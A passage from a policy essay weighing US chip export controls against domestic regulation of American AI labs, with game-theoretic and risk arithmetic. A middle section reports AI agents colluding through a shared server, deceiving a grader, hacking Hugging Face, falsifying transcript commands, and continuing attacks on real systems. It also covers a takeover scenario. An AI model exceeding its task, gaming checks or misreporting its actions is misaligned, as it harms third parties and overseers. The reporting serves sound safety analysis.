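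- **Each team makes its own single decision.** The United States has several frontier labs, and they compete with one another.

That last assumption is the biggest problem for a policy of denying rivals compute while regulating domestic labs lightly. The leading American lab's closest rival may be another American lab. If the two are only weeks apart, the leader has almost no time to use for safety, however far behind the Chinese labs are, and export controls can't widen the gap between American labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

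Amodei noted in 2025 that a law requiring competing companies to take the same precautions would let them slow down together. He also thought companies could help by voluntarily setting an example, since a responsible company makes careless competitors look like targets for regulators. That pressure depends on companies believing that regulation might come.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

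Anthropic's May 2026 essay on competition with China gave the argument a timetable. If the United States and its allies acted quickly, the company wrote, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI. Its essay describes two futures:

- **Democracies lead.** Policymakers tighten controls on compute, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI in democratic countries. Democracies write the rules for AI, and they have their best chance of working with China on safety.
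- **China competes near the frontier.** Policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls. Chinese labs catch up and may overtake American ones, authoritarian governments shape the rules, and the best models make repression possible on a much larger scale.

The essay argues that the first future would be safer because a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments hesitate over safety rules. It also repeats the evidence that Chinese labs have weaker safeguards. Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would make talks on safety more productive, though a government far behind might suspect that any agreement was meant to keep it there.

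The three policies in the first scenario would help create a lead, but they would not make anyone use it for safety. None requires an American lab to test or delay a model. The United States could use all 24 months to gain military power and market share, and the outcome would still fit the scenario's description of a success for democracies. Amodei's 2025 argument was more specific, because he set aside a quarter of the lead for safety.

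One example in the essay shows how a lead can help without a general slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws, only to selected partners. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A longer lead gives more defenders the same chance to repair flaws before attackers can obtain a similar model, provided that labs release such models cautiously.

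The essay also explains why a lead might grow. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and discover better methods, and as models take over more of the research, the best ones help build their successors. This makes an early advantage more valuable, but it also means that a lab that pauses gives up more progress each month. Amodei would soon propose slowing down the same process that could widen the lead.

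### From transparency to mandatory testing

Amodei at first asked little of American labs because he worried that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would impose useless duties and miss the risks that mattered, as he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei expected this information to help legislators write better rules later.

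By June he thought it was time for stronger rules. Mythos had shown that frontier models posed real dangers to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous systems soon after. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing.

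He compared frontier models to airplanes, which can't enter service until they pass safety checks. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents.

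In the same essay he called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He still wanted a large strategic advantage over China, but he no longer thought transparency was enough at home, so his position does not support combining export controls with light domestic rules.

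### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two developments had convinced him to call for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that it had greatly sped up progress since roughly the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

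His plan had three steps, which governments and companies could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination could raise legal problems.
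3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He also explained how labs would use the time, which was unclear in the 2025 argument. He wrote that when people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. With current models, researchers can study how these problems arise and test remedies. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

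A year or two is much more than the six months in his original example. If American labs slowed down alone, a one-year delay would use up half of a 24-month lead, and a two-year delay would use up all of it. Amodei thought coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, but that is possible only if Chinese labs slow down too, either by agreement or because of controls. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) supports pacing on this condition, arguing that the United States must make a serious effort to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint.

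### The leaked bill

Anthropic's legislative draft was much weaker than these essays suggested. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

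The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made three main objections:

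- **Evaluators would not need a license.** They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **A dangerous model would be hard to block.** The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public, but the bill did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
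- **States would lose power.** State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so the bill might make some models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and its treatment of escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, including newer ideas from the pacing essay. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

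Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, quotes the rest of Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino defended court review as a protection against abuse of government power, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that officials could never meet it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters are irreversible.

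Cimino's explanation accounts for why the draft omits pacing, an idea that was only a month old when the draft leaked. It doesn't account for why the evaluators are unlicensed, since Amodei had already asked in June for the government to authorize and inspect them. The bill's imminence test also fits poorly with the case for a lead. A lead gives a country time to deal with a danger early, but officials could order a delay only once the danger was imminent.

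### Five principles for legislation

On November 30, Amodei proposed stronger rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post aimed largely at investors, summarizes four of them, and the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the fourth:

1. **Risk assessment.** Labs would assess each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because a model can escape or fall into a thief's hands before its release.
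2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Labs would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.
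5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. Amodei also considered limiting the compute that labs use for capabilities research as an option for the fifth. That would have restricted American developers through compute, the same input that export controls deny to Chinese developers. He preferred capability thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer.

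He also moved away from the leaked bill on state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that federal legislation should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In his view, complying with the federal legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care.

Amodei's answer to the objection about China has changed since 2025. According to Mowshowitz, he now argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including three pending bills on chips and chipmaking tools. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he is asking American labs to accept limits now, before the United States has the two-year lead in his original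 example. He is asking mainly because he thinks the danger from American models has grown.

Limits such as a 60- to 90-day wait for each new generation of models could use up much of a lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, the total delay would be 12 to 18 months, which is all of a 12-month lead or half to three-quarters of a 24-month one. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

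The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has so far adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen later, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks that is hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop unilaterally. He says Amodei won't adopt the longer waits without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A federal law could provide that guarantee for OpenAI, which export controls on China can't do.

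## The objection that risk from American frontier labs goes unchecked

Export controls can keep chips from Chinese labs, but they don't change how American labs operate. Critics therefore object that the policy doesn't reduce the largest source of loss-of-control risk, which is the American labs. The most capable models are American. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, trailed them in the government hacking tests. A more capable model could do more damage if its developers lost control of it, and researchers have had the least time to study the newest models.

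### Who makes the objection

Some of the critics have worked at the labs they criticize. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff have not absorbed what is at stake. Anthropic's staff understand the danger, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival will be as responsible. Supporters of export controls reason the same way about China, but Coxon was describing how people at one American company think about the others.

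He gave up money by leaving. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' shares vest only after six months, though he still owns equity in OpenAI. Other researchers, particularly at Google, have also resigned over safety.

Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his full post, in which he adds that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of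 less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

These people know the labs from the inside, so their alarm is worth taking seriously. But their numbers are personal guesses, as Mok points out, and Hubinger's estimate covers AI built anywhere, so we can't infer from it how much of the danger comes from American labs. Their position is also compatible with export controls. The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon wants the major US labs to agree on ways to slow or coordinate development. A government could help the labs do that and still deny chips to China.

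### The Hugging Face attack

The critics' best evidence is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another.

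OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to break into the software.

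Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all downloaded software through the same internal server, where some of them noticed traces of other agents and started leaving messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they organized large projects to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others.

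The agents turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. One agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that let them run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they moved deeper into its systems. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

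The damage seems to have been small. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Wijk and colleagues didn't measure the damage, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in. The agreement also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

Several facts make the incident less alarming. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigation found no sign that they wanted power or freedom for its own sake. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for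 AI hacking* (2026) blamed this and similar incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

But switching off the filters explains only why the agents were able to hack, not why hundreds of them attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack, when their instructions limited them to one specified flaw. About 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public. Preventable weaknesses are not very reassuring either if a leading lab fails to prevent them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the first break-ins.

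The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, a recorded command differs from the one the agent actually ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the automated scorer, but people rely on the same records to find out what a model did. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It made mistakes, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

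One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), drew a much more worrying conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, such as single agents editing the tests they had to pass, she feels that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. From there, they could compromise its monitoring and recruit more capable models as the company builds them.

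There is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover, so her "halfway" is an impression. A takeover would also require agents to pursue a hidden aim for months, which these agents did not do. One reader suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to finish its task. That explanation is less sinister, but a more capable system trying equally hard could still cause a disaster.

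### Incidents at other American labs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

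The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Mythos 5** at first reasoned that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The package it published ran on 15 real systems before the website removed it about an hour later.
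- **An internal research model** realized that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the runs in which the model believed what it had been told, but less fair for Opus 4.7. The company also noted that the newest model behaved best, but warned that three isolated cases can't establish a trend.

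Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a rate that still matters when a lab launches tens of thousands of agents for a single test. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to get around a monitor. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. The count includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior. The total is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it suggests that the publicly known cases are a small sample.

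The British government's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

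These incidents show that loss of control is a practical problem at the labs that US policy regulates most lightly. They don't prove that American models are harder to control than Chinese ones, because the American labs looked for incidents and published what they found, whereas a lab that never searches its records will have nothing to report. Victims may not alert the lab either, since the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

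### Whether the risk is really unchecked

American labs do face some checks. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
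2. **An internal checking team.** This team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first commitment covers almost exactly what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack, and it applies during training, before any release. But the accord deliberately creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord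 leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The companies and the administration set the first deadlines on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

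The federal government has applied stronger pressure at least once, when it made Anthropic suspend the public release of its Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the two sides reached an agreement two weeks later, and that Anthropic added a safeguard that also blocks some harmless requests. So the government can stop a release even without a law that requires safety testing. But this depends on officials noticing a danger and deciding to act. Stopping a release also doesn't address models like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, which was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

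**State laws** in California, New York and Illinois require labs to disclose information and report incidents. This makes it harder to hide a problem, but the laws don't make a lab get approval before it trains or uses a model.

California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, counts loss of control as a serious incident only when it causes death or injury. It separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company like OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September.

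**Liability** gives labs another reason to be careful, since people and companies harmed by a model can sue. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the commission could also do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Lawsuits work best when a company can afford to pay for the damage. Damages on the scale of the botnet that Amodei fears would bankrupt most companies, and once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, a bigger one costs it nothing more. Courts also usually act after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

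**Embedded evaluators**, which Anthropic has agreed to accept, could catch problems earlier because they would see a model's training as well as the finished product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the arrangement will work without government enforcement. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires their presence and large fines back them up. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, since they would depend on the labs if the labs paid them well, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn. He expects their relationship with the labs to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

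The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how outside scrutiny works in practice. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and the investigators discovered the tampering with transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions. This is a mild version of the problem Karpf describes, at an organization that was trying hard to be independent. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not have this concern because they would not need an invitation.

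The companies have also restrained themselves at times. On August 28, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, even though the Hugging Face attack had already happened. Less than a month later, in September, it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

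Calling the risk "unchecked" is therefore an exaggeration, but the existing checks have a large gap. No public authority has a clear legal duty to inspect a frontier model while a lab is training or testing it, and the worst incident so far happened at that stage.

### Competition between American labs

As the race model suggests, a national lead over China doesn't give an American lab time to be careful if another American lab is right behind it. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports Coxon's complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic were focused on beating each other. The two labs compete for customers, researchers and investors, and a lab that falls behind loses these to its American rivals first.

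Suppose that lab A is one month ahead of lab B, another American company, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If A spends three months on extra safety work while the others continue, it will still be six months ahead of the Chinese lab but two months behind B. The American lead will shrink by only one month, to eight, because B is now in front. A will have lost first place and perhaps some of its customers. The risk may not have fallen much either, since B will now be the first to reach each new capability.

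If A and B both take the three months, the American lead falls to six months and A stays one month ahead of B. The leading American labs can use the national lead only if they slow down together, by agreement or because a law requires it.

The heads of the leading labs say they would like to slow down together. According to Mok, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing the day he published it. Mok warns that they also have commercial and political reasons for what they say. The accord their companies signed 17 days later includes nothing about limiting the pace of development.

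### Comparing the two sources of risk

Some arithmetic helps to show when each side is right. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose American developers have a 0.9 chance of reaching a dangerous capability in some period, and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if they do. Suppose Chinese developers have a 0.5 chance of reaching it and, because they are less careful, a 15 percent chance of disaster. Then:

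American risk = 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%

Chinese risk = 0.5 × 15% = 7.5%

The total risk is about 12 percent, or slightly less because both disasters could happen. If denial halves the Chinese chance of reaching the capability, the Chinese risk falls by 3.75 percentage points to 3.75 percent, which is a very good result for one policy. But denial does not reduce the American risk of 4.5 percent, which is now more than half of the remaining 8.25 percent.

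Suppose domestic safety rules could instead halve the chance of disaster at American labs. The table compares the two policies under different assumptions about how dangerous each country's developers are. The chances of reaching the capability stay at 0.9 and 0.5.

| Chance of disaster if reached (US, China) | American risk | Chinese risk | Points saved by denial | Points saved by domestic rules | American share of the risk after denial |
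|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 3.75 | 2.25 | 55% |
| 5%, 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 78% |
| 10%, 15% | 9% | 7.5% | 3.75 | 4.5 | 71% |
| 2%, 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 7.5 | 0.9 | 19% |

If Chinese developers are 15 times as likely as American ones to cause a disaster once they reach the capability, as in the last row, defenders of the current policy are right to concentrate on them. The critics are right that most of the danger comes from American developers if both countries' developers are equally careful, as in the second row. The two groups pose equal risk when Chinese developers are 1.8 times as likely to cause a disaster once they reach the capability, because American developers are 1.8 times as likely to reach it (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

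That threshold rises as denial succeeds. Once controls have cut the Chinese chance to 0.25, Chinese developers would have to be 3.6 times as dangerous to remain the larger source of risk. In the first row they are 3 times as dangerous, so after the first round of denial, domestic rules would reduce risk more than halving the Chinese chance again would. Someone who believes export controls work well therefore has more reason to want domestic rules next.

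The answer probably depends on the type of risk. For misuse, the evidence on refusals and open-weight models suggests that Chinese developers may well be more than 1.8 times as dangerous, but only if American safeguards hold. For loss of control, there is little evidence that Chinese labs are any worse, and the best-documented failures are American, so the second row is a better guide and the critics have the stronger case.

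The two risks are connected, although the example treats them as separate. A race could make American labs less careful, which would raise the American figure. Domestic rules could also lower the Chinese figure. Suppose better security at American labs made their models harder to steal or copy. If this cut the Chinese chance of reaching the capability from 0.5 to 0.4, the risk in the first row would fall by 1.5 points without keeping any more chips out of China.

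## The objection that denying chips makes the race more dangerous

People who worry about American labs can still support export controls and ask for domestic rules too, but other critics think the controls themselves add to the danger. A government that sees a rival getting ahead in developing a decisive technology may try to steal it, sabotage it or go to war over it, and will have less reason to trust any agreement the rival offers. If these critics are right, denying China chips could reduce the risk from Chinese labs but still increase the total risk.

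### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, work through this danger in detail. They consider a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their opponents are people who want the United States to build it first, through something like the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman don't try to predict whether ASI is coming. They start from two assumptions that a supporter of racing needs, and ask what else follows from them:

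- **ASI gives a decisive military advantage.** The first state to build it could dominate every state without it. Its abilities would have to improve so suddenly that rivals could not keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.
- **Governments are rational and well informed.** They care most about their own survival, and they know what ASI could do. A government that didn't know would have no reason to race.

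These assumptions imply a risk of war. If the United States were close to building ASI, China would see a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project was finished. It might attack data centers or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which the United States could avoid this risk. China might not understand the importance of ASI, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which is difficult because the data centers are so large. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself.

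That last possibility creates a problem for the argument that a lead gives labs time for safety. China can expect to win only if the race is close, and in a close race the leader has no extra time to be careful. Export controls that work would give American labs that time, but on these assumptions they would also take away China's hope of winning and so give it a reason to attack.

China could also steal the American work, as Soviet spies stole key information from the Manhattan Project, and this would shrink the American lead. Better security at American labs could prevent theft, but it might also give China more reason to use force.

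Katzke and Futerman argue that the military assumption makes the risk of developers losing control of ASI worse, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It could gain a decisive lead over every rival only if its abilities improved extremely fast, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. A race would also draw money and researchers away from that work.

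Even an ASI that stayed under control could damage liberal democracy. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A racing government would also develop the system quickly and secretly, with little public oversight. These risks weaken the usual argument for an American victory, that it would protect democracy from authoritarian rule.

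The argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who supports chip controls to delay dangerous open-weight models doesn't need to believe in a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the ordinary policy of staying ahead in technology. But Amodei has compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines. That comparison, which Chinese officials can also read, comes close to Katzke and Futerman's first assumption.

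The risk of an attack is also hard to judge. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. An attack on American data centers could itself threaten China's survival, and a cautious government might prefer to rely on theft and faster development for as long as it could.

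### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Supporters of racing often accept that it is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing create a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

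They illustrate this with the following payoffs. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing, since racing alone still risks war and loss of control. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It is stable for both countries to hold back and also stable for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

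The payoffs also determine how much a country needs to trust its rival. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed a lot.

But that low threshold depends on assigning a payoff of 0 to a country that holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that such a country could end up at its rival's mercy, which they describe as a worst-case outcome for a state. If that payoff were −50 and the others stayed the same, a country would need to be about 86 percent sure that its rival would hold back too before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a country that races can also end up at its rival's mercy, so the payoff for racing should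 be much lower too. The numbers are too uncertain to show that weak verification would be enough.

Another of their examples supports denial. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A rational American government would go ahead. If chip controls cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. Denial can therefore weaken the American motive to race, but this helps only if the United States then holds back. The controls do not reduce China's fear of an American ASI.

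Critics doubt that real governments are in a trust dilemma. Companies earn money from better models, and a government may follow their interests even if mutual restraint would be safer for the country. Political leaders may also value dominance more than their citizens do. Either motive would raise the payoff for racing alone and make the game more like a prisoner's dilemma again.

Verification is another weak point. Katzke and Futerman concede that general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and inspectors would see too many secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to identify, since it would need the very largest data centers. Critics reply that commercial models may improve gradually until they reach superintelligence, in which case there would be no separate project to ban. In the past year, commercial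 labs have used their own models to speed up AI research, which supports the critics' view. A government might also hide a data center inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, especially if better methods reduced the number of chips it needed.

### What denial costs over a decade

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a different case against the controls. His article in ChinAI, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputes the claim in Anthropic's May 2026 essay that the next two years will be decisive in the competition with China. Ding suggests that forecasts of transformative AI keep slipping, noting that in January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic now says 2028.

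Ding studies how general-purpose technologies spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He expects AI to spread slowly too, because organizations have to change how they work. Three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday for a time cleaning up bad AI output, and an entire economy or army would have far more to adjust.

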